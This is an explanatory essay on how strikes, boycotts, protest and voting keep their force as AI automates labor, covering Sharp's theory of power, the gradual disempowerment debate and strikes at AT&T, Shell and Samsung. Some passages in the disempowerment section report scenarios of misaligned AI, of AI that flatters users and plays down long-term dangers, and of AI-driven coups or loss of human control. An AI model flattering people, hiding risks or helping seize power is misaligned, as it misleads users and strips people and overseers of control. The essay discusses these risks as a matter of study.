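# Strikes, Boycotts, Votes and Protest When Production No Longer Needs Human Labor

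## What firms and states need from people, and how resistance uses it

People who hold no high office make firms and governments change course mainly through strikes, consumer boycotts, mass protest, civil disobedience and voting. In a strike, workers stop working until an employer or a government meets their demands. In a boycott, customers stop buying. Protesters gather in public to show how many they are and how strongly they object. People who practice civil disobedience openly break a law, usually without violence, because they oppose it or a related policy. Voters choose who governs, or settle a question directly in a referendum.

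Some forms of resistance work because somebody needs the people who take part. A strike hurts an employer who cannot run the plant without the strikers. Artificial intelligence and robotics may reduce that need, since machines could do the work that strikers refuse to do. But firms and states get more than work from people, and some forms of resistance do not depend on anyone needing the participants.

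### Leverage and dependence

Leverage is the ability to make a firm or government change what it does by causing it a loss it cannot easily avoid. When dockworkers refuse to unload ships, they cost the shipping line money. If the line can send its ships to the next harbor for a small fee, the dockworkers have little leverage, however many of them walk out.

A firm or state depends on a group of people when it needs something they supply and can withhold. This dependence is the usual source of leverage, though a crowd that blocks a highway can create problems for a government that needs nothing from anyone in the crowd. Dependence can also be indirect, when the target does not need the resisting group but needs a third party who will act for the group. In *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*, the historian Kevin Young argues that the movement behind the US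 Civil Rights Act of 1964 won because it hurt white business owners, who did not make the law themselves.

People supply at least six things that they can withhold:

- Productive labor, the work that makes and delivers goods and services.
- Spending. Firms need customers, and governments need the sales taxes and employment that come with them.
- Taxes on wages, property and trade. Refusal is harder where employers deduct the tax before workers see the money.
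- Data, meaning the records of what people write, buy and look at, which firms use to run their services and to train AI systems.
- Coercive labor, the work of soldiers, police, guards and officials who carry out a state's orders.
- Obedience. Most people follow most laws without anyone standing over them, which spares the state the expense of enforcing each one.

### Sharp's theory of power

The best-known account of why withholding cooperation works comes from the American political scientist Gene Sharp, whose ideas activists often learn in training. In *Social Power and Political Freedom*, Sharp (1980) argued that a ruler is no stronger in body and mind than anyone else, so his power must come from outside him. It comes from people's belief that he has a right to rule, and from money, manpower, skills, administrators, police, prisons and courts. All of these depend on the cooperation of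 the general population and of the people he pays, whom Sharp calls "helpers" and agents. Sharp therefore rejected the common picture of a ruler's power as a granite mountain, which people can only hand to a new owner or blow up. When people withdraw their cooperation, the ruler grows weaker roughly in proportion to what he has lost. If they can keep this up despite punishment, the regime is close to its end.

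Sharp argued that isolated individuals rarely threaten a determined ruler, so people need groups that can act independently, such as churches, occupational associations, towns or political parties. Where the state has absorbed or broken up such groups, a whole population may detest its ruler and still be unable to withdraw cooperation together. Success also depends on the resisters' skill and on what Sharp calls the ruler's "relative need" for what they supply.

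The standard criticism of the theory is that some subjects supply nothing the ruler needs. A government that wants a region's minerals and brings in its own miners loses no output when the inhabitants stop work. Sharp's proportional rule implies the same, because a group that contributes nothing to the ruler's power takes nothing away by withdrawing. His wording leaves room for such cases, but his general claim that all rulers depend on their subjects makes them easy to overlook. A defender of Sharp can reply that the ruler still needs these people to obey, since a population that ignores orders is expensive to control. That is true, but the ruler then most needs the soldiers and police who control the population. The population has leverage only if controlling it costs a great deal or if the soldiers might refuse to do it.

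Martin and Varney (2003), in *Nonviolence theory*, find a different weakness, which matters more for firms. Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects. Martin and Varney judge that this division fits the 1998 movement that forced President Suharto of Indonesia to resign. It fits much less well the campaign against the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, a proposed treaty on foreign investors' rights, because that campaign faced no single ruler whom people could disobey. The division also fits firms poorly, because most managers in a large company both give and take orders, and the balance of power between buyer and seller changes from one purchase to the next. For firms, it is therefore more useful to ask what they need, and from whom, than whether people consent.

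### Productive and coercive labor

Sharp's distinction between the population and the paid helpers becomes more important once machines can produce things. A state that owned automated mines, farms and factories could stop needing most of its people's labor, but it might still need thousands of people to guard the mines, patrol the streets, staff the prisons and sign the orders. A general strike of factory and transport workers would then do little harm to the state, but it could still fall if the police refused to obey. Automated firms would be in a similar position, since they rely on police and courts to keep out trespassers and enforce contracts.

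Conversely, surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could reduce the number of police and soldiers a government needs while people still drive the trucks and repair the power lines. Progress in automating one kind of labor is weak evidence of progress in automating the other.

### Four ways of resisting

Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action under three headings: protest and persuasion; noncooperation, such as strikes, boycotts and tax refusal; and intervention, such as sit-ins and occupations. He treated elections separately, as one of the traditional controls on rulers whose limits had become clear, so a comparison that includes voting needs slightly different categories.

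People withhold when they stop supplying something the target needs. They obstruct when they interfere with something the target can do without their help, for instance by blocking a gate. They persuade when they change what officials, soldiers, customers or other citizens believe or want. They decide by legal right when the law makes their choice binding, as when voters remove a government.

Only withholding requires the target to need the resisters. Obstruction requires access to a place or system that the target uses, and enough people to hold it for a while. A legal right to decide has an effect only if officials and courts carry out the decision. Persuasion requires an audience within reach. Mohandas Gandhi, who led India's campaigns against British rule, hoped that the suffering of protesters would change their opponents' hearts. Martin and Varney see a difficulty with this when the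 opponents are far away, and they point out that bomber crews are far less affected by what their bombs do than soldiers are by fighting hand to hand.

Most forms of resistance work in more than one of these ways.

| Form | How it mainly works | How else it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | Withholding productive labor | Pickets obstruct deliveries; strikers win public sympathy |
| Consumer boycott | Withholding spending | Persuading, when bad publicity changes what other customers think of a firm |
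| Mass protest | Persuading officials and the public | Obstructing streets; withholding labor, if protesters also stay away from work |
| Civil disobedience | Withholding obedience | Obstructing, as in a blockade; persuading, when others see people accept punishment |
| Voting | Deciding by legal right | Persuading, when even a losing vote shows parties what people want |

Gandhi's salt march of 1930 combined several of them. The British claimed a monopoly on making salt in India and taxed its sale. Gandhi walked for 24 days to the sea to make salt illegally, and people across the country broke the salt laws too, withholding both obedience and revenue. The march gathered supporters along the way, and the campaign won sympathy abroad as the authorities beat and arrested those who took part. A strike at an automated plant might also change some minds, even if it didn't stop production.

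### When a target gives in

Resistance can cause its target losses and still fail if the target would rather bear them than agree. The political scientist Joseph Luders, who studied the US civil rights movement, proposed that a target tends to concede when the disruption cost exceeds the concession cost. The disruption cost is what the target loses while the resistance lasts, and the concession cost is what it loses by giving the resisters what they ask for. Turner and De Fazio explain this rule and test it on Northern Ireland in *Vacillators or Resisters?*.

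Suppose a strike costs a warehouse company $2 million a week, and the raise the strikers want would cost it $6 million over the life of the contract. If managers expect the strike to last five weeks, they face a loss of $10 million and do better to agree. The threat works as long as the strikers can credibly stay out for more than three weeks. Now suppose the company installs machines that prevent nine-tenths of the loss. Each week then costs it $200,000, and the strikers would have to stay out for more than thirty weeks for the raise to be cheaper than the strike. They could still win a $500,000 demand, because a five-week strike would cost the company $1 million. In this example, automation reduces what a strike can win by nine-tenths. The strikers would lose all their leverage over output only if the machines could prevent the whole loss.

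Luders predicts that a movement's target will respond in one of four ways, depending on how much it would lose from disruption and from granting the demand. It resists if it would lose little from disruption and much from conceding, and accommodates the movement if the reverse is true. If both losses would be large, it vacillates between token concessions, negotiation and repression. If both would be small, it goes along with local custom. The same tactic can affect two targets very differently because, as Luders (2012) argues in *Local Struggles*, each one bases its estimate of these losses on its own exposure and on what it expects third parties to do. A boycott that hurts a downtown store would hardly affect a factory with distant customers.

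Turner and De Fazio accept the rule as a starting point but think it leaves out ideology and emotion. Their main evidence is the case of William Craig, Northern Ireland's minister of home affairs in 1968, when Catholics and their allies were marching for fair housing and equal voting rights. The marches were increasingly damaging the government, especially after Irish television filmed police beating marchers in Derry, but concessions would have angered its Protestant supporters. Under Luders's scheme, Craig should have vacillated. Instead he resisted throughout, banned marches even when senior police officers had not advised it, and lost his cabinet post.

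The rule is best read as a tendency, probably a stronger one for firms, which count most of their losses in money, than for governments. It could be made to fit Craig's case by counting the loss of hard-line supporters as part of his concession cost, and he did go on to lead a hard-line movement. But if every conviction counts as a cost, the rule fits anything a politician does and can't be used to predict what one will do.

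### The hypothesis, and how far it holds in late 2026

The hypothesis is that machines can do the productive labor that people refuse to do, quickly and cheaply enough that withholding work no longer threatens output. This does not require mass unemployment, because a firm may keep employing people for years after it could manage without them, and those people lose their leverage while they still have jobs. The hypothesis also does not assume that machines have replaced soldiers and police, that people have stopped spending, or that they have lost the vote. Some writers make the further claim that political rights themselves depend on being needed.

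The most direct measurement for work done on a computer comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 240 projects, nearly all of them jobs that freelancers had already completed, including architectural plans, animated videos, games and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best result was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026, and about 21% for its nearest listed rivals. Price is unlikely to protect the freelancers,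 because in the July tests the Center for AI Safety allowed the leading model $150 per project, while the professionals had charged about $630 on average. The models also did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer.

Even so, if all of a client's freelancers had refused to work in November 2026, machines could not have done most of these projects acceptably. The index also covers only part of the economy, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labor, teamwork, and work that involves dealing with the client, such as tutoring. The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's tasks, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the leading models scored 65% on average. The following month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two newest,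 met Epoch's standard for an employee. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges the newest model close to expert level at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. The hypothesis is therefore already partly true for some kinds of digital work, and the share of projects that machines can complete grew more than sixteenfold in about a year. The index provides no evidence either way about nurses, electricians, truck drivers and warehouse crews, who can still stop an economy that needs them.

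## The argument that people lose political power when their work is not needed

Two works from 2025 argued in detail that political rights depend on people being needed. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, argued that people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI system tries to seize power. *The Intelligence Curse*, published a few months later by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compared a state funded by AI to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and has little need to tax its people's work.

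Both arguments rest on four premises:

- Governments and firms treat people well largely because they need them.
- AI will remove that need.
- Legal rights such as the vote lose their force when nobody needs the people who hold them.
- People will not secure their position by other means before this happens.

Critics have attacked all four. They also disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether the process would leave everyone without power or leave a few people with all of it. That dispute matters less to someone deciding whether to strike or vote, because ordinary people lose their influence either way.

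### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

According to Drago and Laine, states and large companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and affect whether those in charge stay in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. A government that taxes its citizens' earnings gains from building schools and roads and running fair courts. Silicon Valley firms gave programmers free meals and did their laundry for a similar reason, since these perks might stop employees from leaving for a competitor.

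Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, restated this argument in an interview that the 80,000 Hours podcast released in January 2026. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said, pointing out that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He considers democracy less important than being needed, and would be less frightened by a government of machines that still needed people than by a government of humans that did not.

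The historical evidence comes largely from war. Drago and Laine take an example from the political scientist MacInnes and colleagues, who study how competition between states shapes their institutions. Because bronze was scarce, only a small elite in chariots could carry bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth spread more widely. Duvenaud adds that Prussia began to educate its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed trained men, although the elite disliked the idea. He reasons that if competition forced states to empower people, it could also push states to disempower them.

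These cases support the claim that people can gain when rulers need them. They provide less evidence about what happens to rights that people already hold when the need disappears. Being needed is also not enough by itself, as medieval peasants found. They grew all the food and had almost no say in politics. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, explains this with a formula:

Power ⇔ (Violence or Work) and Coordination

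A group has a say in how its state is run if and only if its members can act together and it either can fight or does work the state needs. Peasants did the work but were too poor, scattered and illiterate to act together. Soviet citizens could read and had telephones, but the state watched and censored every channel they might have used to organize.

Borretti then acknowledges that rich countries have not become less democratic, even though most of their workers have moved into services, where a strike is less likely to stop the delivery of food or fuel. Borretti answers that the rest of the workforce protects everyone. About 80% of the French economy is services, but workers in the remaining 20% can still paralyze the country. Borretti dislikes this answer because it is hard to refute. If it is right, democracy can survive until machines do all the material work, so no amount of stable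 democracy before then counts against it. Borretti also notes that the formula leaves out priests, who have held power without fighting or doing the work that keeps a state supplied.

Critics doubt that American democracy survives mainly because labor receives roughly 60% of the country's income. In their view, democracies last because people obey officials who took office under rules that everyone recognizes, and such rules can outlive the conditions that produced them. They say a factory owner depends on these rules much as a voter without a job does, since he can't defend his factory against its workers by force and keeps it only because the police and courts respect his ownership. Defenders of the argument reply that the owner, the workers and the state each have a reason to follow the rules as long as each needs the others. Without that need, they expect habit to preserve the rules for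 a while, until one party discovers that it can break them without consequences.

### Whether AI removes the need

Drago and Laine argue that AI differs from earlier inventions in who earns the income. The plow and the steam engine made workers more productive, and workers could bargain for part of the gain. AI that can do any job resembles an oil field, which takes a lot of capital to develop and pays its owner. Governments would then collect most of their revenue from companies that make or use AI.

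Drago and Laine propose a test for whether the curse is taking hold, which is whether other states' revenue comes to look like that of oil producers. Oil brings in about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. The test is useful because anyone can check the figures, but it measures only where the money comes from. A government might raise corporate taxes because its voters demanded a share of the profits from AI, and Norway serves its citizens well despite depending heavily on oil.

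The standard economic reply to the claim that machines will leave people without work is that people can still sell their labor at some wage, even if machines are better at everything, because machines have more valuable things to do. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks the trouble of employing people could exceed the value of what they produce. He says that employers would not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and that a hospital would seem irresponsible if it let a human surgeon operate when a machine was safer.

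People could also lose their leverage while keeping their jobs. The economist Alex Imas expects employment to move into "relational" work such as therapy, teaching, live performance and hospitality, where customers pay partly for the human being. Borretti replies that nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters or personal chefs went on strike. That seems right for podcasters but less convincing for nurses and childcare workers, whom Imas also lists, because patients and parents would notice at once. It is less clear whether the government would need to act. Drago and Laine agree that most parents would want a human teacher, but they think a state that gains nothing from educated citizens would have no financial reason to pay one.

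In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson disputes that losing wages means losing economic power. He argues that if AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and could have AI advisers invest the money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and hand out the proceeds.

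Kulveit and Duvenaud answer that both solutions make people more dependent on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the taxes. A pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, he has no wage to fall back on. Davidson replies, correctly, that property already depends entirely on the state, but losing that fallback is still a real change. Duvenaud also doubts that most people would own much of the new wealth. When he gave the interview in August 2025, ordinary savers had no direct way to buy shares in AI companies such as Anthropic and xAI. He compares these savers with the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, yet missed most of the wealth it created.

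Davidson himself expects only a small fraction of people to own significant capital. His objection therefore supports the claim that some humans will stay rich, but it gives little reason to think that people whose leverage came from their work will keep political power.

### Whether rights lose their force

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken strikes directly, because machines can do the strikers' work. Boycotts would weaken too as people lose their wages and firms sell more to one another and less to households. Protest would become easier for the authorities to predict and prevent, since AI can sort through far more surveillance data than human analysts. Elections would still be held, but they would decide less.

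This argument differs from the usual worry about AI and elections. According to *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, the dangers that experts mention most often are deepfakes, swarms of automated accounts and polarized social media. These distort what voters believe but leave the balance of power mostly unchanged. Kulveit and colleagues worry that accurate votes by well-informed people will no longer change what the government does.

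Duvenaud describes how people could lose political power when their work is not needed. Voters who fear for their jobs will elect politicians who promise to keep people in work or in charge of important decisions. A country that kept this promise would fall behind its rivals, so the politicians will be unable to keep it, and the same thing will happen after the next election. He adds that governments rarely put matters they consider vital to a public vote, and that none ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons.

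Duvenaud also expects conflict over money to make governments less tolerant. If people live on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, a group can get richer only by persuading the government to pay it more. Many citizens would become full-time activists. Governments can tolerate blocked roads today because most people have to be at work, but he thinks they could not if 30% or 40% of the population had time to join in. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out a tension between the claim that people would lose power and the claim that they would have more time and better tools for making trouble. Duvenaud agreed, and said this ability to make trouble is what would lead governments to restrict them.

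His examples come from Canada. He believes officials would have preferred longer COVID-19 lockdowns and that the government ended them partly because the economy needed people to move around. In the summer of 2025, the province of New Brunswick banned walks in the woods because it was worried about forest fires, but let industry continue. Truckers who objected to a vaccine rule were able to drive to the capital and honk for weeks because they had trucks, which he expects nobody to have in the future.

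The New Brunswick ban fits his argument best, because the same government treated useful and useless activity differently at the same time. His account of the lockdowns is a guess about officials' motives. The truckers relied on parking heavy vehicles in the capital, not on leaving goods undelivered, so their protest mostly shows how automation could affect obstruction. People who lost access to trucks could still block a road with their bodies, though police can move people more easily than trucks.

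The main objection to this part of the argument is that voters do not depend on anyone's kindness, because the state collects taxes by force and, in a democracy, voters decide who commands that force. A company that owned every robot in the country would still have to pay whatever the legislature demanded, unless it was ready to fight the army. AI might make the vote more effective, because machines that follow the law leave officials less room to ignore it. Democracies also have an accepted way of replacing their leaders, which makes them harder to overthrow than monarchies.

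Those who accept the argument answer that somebody has to give the army its orders. A general or president who wants to ignore an election today needs thousands of people to go along, and any of them might refuse or warn others. A fully automated army removes that obstacle. The critics concede this point and conclude that automated forces need stronger legal checks. Both sides therefore agree that voters keep their power if whoever wins the election controls the machines that enforce the law.

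Kulveit doubts that formal authority would be enough even then. The British tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no real say in how the government spends it. Voters could likewise keep their formal authority but lose real control. Critics object that kings did not lose their power quietly. The English Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining power partly because they knew this history. If the critics are right, voters would see an open confrontation before they lost control. They might still lose it, because by then they could no longer threaten to stop the economy.

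### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of the economy and of political decisions, but may live better than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably meet their own needs or protect themselves.

Duvenaud expects the relative kind to come first and perhaps to last a long time. Goods and services become cheap, and people live in comfort while the machine economy grows. The danger comes when that economy grows so large that land or energy becomes scarce again. An acre that feeds one family could then power a vast number of AI systems, and the people who run the economy might see the family's use of it as wasteful and selfish.

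This further step requires additional premises. One critic estimates that feeding everyone alive costs about 1% of world output, a share that would fall as the economy grew. Wiblin suggested that people could reserve part of the Earth for themselves by agreement and leave the rest of the solar system to the machines. Duvenaud asked who could make such a promise on behalf of everyone, and compared people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government might protect the jungle, but it would disappear if many landowners each expanded a little. He calls this one of the less certain parts of his case.

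Strikes, votes and protest would lose their force in the relative stage. People could therefore lose their leverage while their living standards were rising, which would give them little reason to use it before it was gone.

### Whether people will secure their position in time

Davidson thinks we have reason to worry less because the process would be slow. People would watch it happen, understand it better than anyone can now, and have powerful AI to help them respond, while a coup may be over before anyone can react. This reasoning works best if people notice the problem while they still have leverage, which a long period of comfort would make less likely.

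Davidson's more basic objection is that gradual disempowerment can't plausibly happen unless AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't do what the people responsible for it want, or a small group of humans ends up in control. He argues that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. Truthful AI systems will tell these people if they are about to lose power, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

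Other critics go further and argue that the people in charge would not need to agree, because shareholders, directors and presidents each want to keep their own power and will choose arrangements that preserve it. One of Kulveit's coauthors responded with a simple model in which two groups of people compete with the help of AI and only the more powerful group survives. The reckless group tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The cautious group asks for the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The coauthor expects the reckless group to win and its people to lose control.

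A critic replied that the cautious group can stay in charge with almost no competitive disadvantage if its AI is aligned, because the AI can compete just as hard and let the people decide how to use what it wins. If alignment takes extra work, the disadvantage can be large. Suppose the group must pause for a month, and its starting position is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. It is still in front after the pause only if it began more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. If the month's work succeeds half the time, the group's chance of winning with aligned AI is 2/6 × 1/2, or one in six, compared with one in two without the pause. The critic sees this as a single loss in a race to build AI, after which the winners could stay in control. Kulveit's coauthor expects caution to slow careful groups down again with every new generation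 of AI, so that they keep losing ground.

The coauthors also doubt that leaders will act as sensibly as Davidson supposes. Political leaders already often appoint bad advisers, and some might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterward. Even leaders who want to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace labor before it provides much better ways to reach agreements. Duvenaud adds that governments may not allow the public to have AI that is good at organizing protests.

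Davidson tried to build the best case against his own view and found it more persuasive than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete, and customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers. Duvenaud thinks gradual disempowerment will most likely go some way and then end in a coup or a sudden loss of control, perhaps after much of the military has been automated. He estimates a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100, whether from sudden or gradual causes. The two disagree less about ordinary citizens than their conclusions suggest. Davidson accepts that states will have less reason to serve citizens whose labor has no economic value, and that power could pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials.

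### What evidence would bear on the premises

All four premises are empirical, but evidence is easier to find for some than for others. Researchers can test whether institutions serve people because they need them by studying how governments treated groups before and after their labor lost its value, and how they treated groups whose labor never had value to the state that ruled them. These cases are most useful when the group kept its legal rights, because need and rights usually occur together and either could explain good treatment.

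The decline in the need for people's work is the easiest part of the argument to measure. Tax records show how much of a government's revenue comes from wages and household spending. Strikes show how much output a firm loses when its workers stop work. The number of soldiers and police per unit of equipment shows how much a state still relies on people to enforce its orders.

There is less evidence about whether rights lose their force, since no state has yet done entirely without its people's labor. Oil states that hold elections come closest, though even they need soldiers, officials and oil workers. If the argument is right, then as automation advances at different speeds in different countries, governments will become less responsive to voters in the countries where they need voters least. If responsiveness stays the same while taxes on wages shrink to a small part of revenue, that will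 be evidence against the argument.

The claim that people will act too late is a forecast. Laws that share out the income from AI, or that put automated forces under the control of courts and legislatures, would be evidence against it if they passed before the machines arrived. Some of Duvenaud's coauthors are working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of precise questions that forecasters could bet on. Duvenaud says this is difficult because many of the obvious measures are consistent with people either gaining or losing influence. A citizen who lets AI make more of her decisions may be doing either, and humans' share of national income would mean little if people and machines began to merge and disagreed about who counts as human.

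## Strikes in workplaces that can run without the strikers

Strikers stop working and give up their wages, expecting the employer to lose so much output that it offers better terms before their savings and the union's strike fund run out. The employer's loss depends on the share of production that stops, which can be far smaller than the share of employees who walk out.

### Structural power

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright used the term structural power for the leverage workers have because of their place in the economy. He contrasted it with associational power, which workers gain by organizing in unions and parties. Beverly Silver, a sociologist who studied labor unrest around the world, divided structural power into two forms. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when employers find it hard to hire others like them. They have workplace bargaining power when their position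 in the production process lets a few of them stop many others from working.

Workers have marketplace power when their skills are scarce and workplace power when a stoppage would do a lot of harm. A programmer with a rare skill has marketplace power even if nobody notices when she takes a week off. Thousands of people could learn to operate a crane at a busy port in a month, but the operators still have workplace power because ships can't wait that long. Machines that can do a job weaken both kinds of power, since an employer can buy more of them when workers are scarce and install them where a stoppage would do the most harm.

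Employers ran largely automatic workplaces through strikes long before modern AI. The closest cases come from telephone exchanges and oil refineries.

### The AT&T strikes of 1983 and 1986

In August 1983, three unions with 675,000 members struck AT&T, which then ran most of the US telephone network. According to APWU's *Labor History* (2025), a column in the American postal workers' union magazine, AT&T wanted employees to pay their entire health insurance premiums. It had also failed to address their fears about jobs and pensions, although the government was about to break it up.

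Callers noticed very little disruption. Machines connected most calls, and managers working shifts of more than 12 hours covered much of the rest. The Christian Science Monitor's *Automation turns job security into major union battle cry* described the public as pleasantly surprised by how well the system worked without the strikers.

Even so, AT&T settled after 22 days and agreed to higher wages, cost-of-living adjustments and better health plans. The contract also helped workers who would lose their jobs to automation. Those with little seniority could claim up to $2,500 for retraining or moving, and longer-serving employees who left could draw a supplementary income for four years. Workers moved to lower-level jobs because of new technology would keep their old pay for three years. AT&T also put $36 million into a training program.

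The APWU column attributes the strike's success to the strikers' absence from repair and installation work. Hurricane Alicia hit Texas in the second week and damaged the network, and the managers could not keep up. As a union's account of a union victory, the column may overstate how much the delays hurt. The Christian Science Monitor pointed to AT&T's strong finances and growing business, which made it easier to be generous. The training money was about 0.5% of the nearly $7 billion AT&T expected to earn that year. The two explanations are compatible, because moderate losses will often lead a company to settle if the settlement is cheap.

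AT&T did not promise to keep people in their jobs. Audrey Freedman, a labor economist, told the newspaper that American companies usually answer demands for job security with money because they want to be able to cut their payrolls when business is bad.

The largest of the three unions, the Communications Workers of America, struck AT&T again in 1986 with 155,000 members. By then, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AT&T appears to hold upper hand in labor dispute*, machines handled 90% of long-distance calls without an operator. The operators could therefore have held up only the other 10%, and AT&T sent more than 10,000 managers to replace 36,000 operators on those calls.

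One telecommunications analyst expected the strike to have no effect on AT&T for 30 days. Business customers already waited about three months for new equipment, so AT&T would lose few sales from a short delay. AT&T had also divided the unions. The electricians' union had joined the strike in 1983, but in 1986 its leader accepted an 8% raise over three years with no cost-of-living adjustment, much like the offer that the communications workers had rejected. The 1986 bargaining produced the Alliance for Employee Growth and Development, a retraining body that AT&T and its unions ran together. But the electricians' union also took part in the Alliance without having gone on strike, so the Alliance is weak evidence of what the strike won.

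Once engineers have built and tested a telephone exchange, it can connect calls for weeks with little attention. The strikers were mainly withholding repairs and new installations, which customers miss only gradually. Automation had therefore made strikes take longer to do damage, so the union needed more money to keep its members on strike.

### The 1980 refinery strike

Oil refineries also need few people to run them, though those people must be skilled. In January 1980, members of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers (OCAW) walked out of refineries across the United States, including Shell's refining and chemical complex at Deer Park, near Houston. Two days later, Shell printed the first issue of The Inside Story (1980), a newsletter for the staff who had stayed. Gary Dillard thanked them in it for the best takeover he had ever seen and said the complex continued "to produce at capacity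 subject to crude availability."

Many of these replacements were supervisors and technicians who had once done the operators' jobs. Shell also added employees without that experience after training them in operations, safety and firefighting. Some staff slept at the plant in the first days, and the operating crews worked seven days a week for the first couple of weeks. Shell reported in The Inside Story's *OCAW Charges Unfounded* (1980) that by mid-February it had trained enough people to give everyone days off.

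The newsletter was meant to keep up morale, and its editors had no reason to print bad news about output. The union claimed that tired and inexperienced people were running a dangerous plant while most of its trained firefighters were on strike. Some refineries elsewhere shut down, so not every company managed as well as Shell did at Deer Park. But if the newsletter is roughly right, Shell's position improved as the strike went on, because its replacements became more skilled and better rested each week. During the 1983 telephone strike, by contrast, repairs piled up.

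The threat of a strike may have won the workers some concessions. In the weeks before the walkout, Shell raised its wage offer from 8% to 9% and its extra monthly contribution to family health insurance from $8 to $10. The strike then lasted about three months, which suggests that the oil companies could hold out. Refinery workers did not strike on that scale again until 2015, according to Early's *In 3,800-Worker Strike, the Ghost of Tony Mazzocchi Still Haunts Big Oil*. Managers had shown that they could run a refinery without the strikers, but workers may have had other reasons for staying at work.

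AT&T and Shell had automated enough of their work that managers and technicians could do the rest, at least for a while. A strike can therefore lose most of its force long before a workplace is fully automated.

### Bottleneck tasks

Automation can also make a strike more powerful when the strikers do a bottleneck task, a step that someone must do for the rest of production to continue, however few people do it. Suppose two plants each earn $1 million a day. One loses 5% of its output when 1,000 workers strike, while the other stops when 20 do. In both disputes, the union pays each striker $100 a day and wants a raise of $10,000 a year for each of them.

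| | 1,000 strikers, 5% of output lost | 20 strikers, all output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Company's loss per day | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Union's strike pay per day | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of the raise for one year | $10 million | $200,000 |
| Length of strike that costs the company as much as a year's raise | 200 days | Under 5 hours |

The union with 1,000 strikers spends twice as much each day as the company loses. It would have to strike for more than six months, and spend $20 million, before a year's raise would cost the company less than the strike. The 20 strikers could win the same raise within a morning, and could reasonably ask for much more.

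Suppose a plant needs all 1,000 of its workers to keep production running. The company automates 980 of the jobs, but the machines still need 20 people to restart them when they jam. Those 20 can stop as much production as all 1,000 could before, and meeting their demands costs the company far less. Partial automation therefore raises the leverage of the workers who remain, but they lose it when the company automates the last 20 jobs, because a strike then costs the company nothing.

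Workers who do a single step of production can stop it by striking only if production can't continue without that step and nobody else can do it soon enough. The operators at Shell's Deer Park refinery did work that the plant needed every hour, but Shell had other people who could do it. If the only jobs left were ones like cleaning the canteen, a strike by the remaining employees wouldn't affect output.

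The 20 workers' demands also have a limit. The company could train 20 stand-ins and pay each $150,000 a year to be available, for a total of $3 million, or three days' earnings. If the workers asked for much more than that, the company would be better off paying the stand-ins. After a successful strike, it would also have a strong reason to automate that step next, because managers would know exactly where they are vulnerable.

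The 980 people who lost their jobs also gain nothing from the bottleneck unless the remaining 20 are willing to strike on their behalf.

### Samsung in 2026

Samsung Electronics, the world's largest maker of memory chips, came close to testing these ideas in 2026. On April 23, many workers attended a rally at its Pyeongtaek factory complex, then skipped the night shift. The union said output fell 18% in memory and 58% in the foundry business, which makes chips that other companies design. Samsung declined to comment, according to Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops 18% overnight as workers protest over pay* (2026).

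The union then called an 18-day strike to start on May 21, and its lawyer expected about 50,500 people to take part. Tom Hsu, an analyst at the research firm TrendForce, predicted that memory production would stay at full capacity because the plants that process silicon wafers are highly automated. AFP's *Union calls strike at South Korea chip giant Samsung Electronics* (2026) quoted Hsu as saying that only the other chip businesses were likely to suffer.

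Hsu and the union agreed that memory lines need people less than foundry lines do, but disagreed about whether memory output would fall at all. The union had a reason to report a large loss. A single shift is also a poor guide to an 18-day strike, because managers who expect a strike can prepare for it, and machines that run well overnight may need repairs within two weeks. A court in Suwon had also just ordered staffing and operations to stay at normal levels during any walkout, which would have limited the damage regardless of how much the machines could do without workers.

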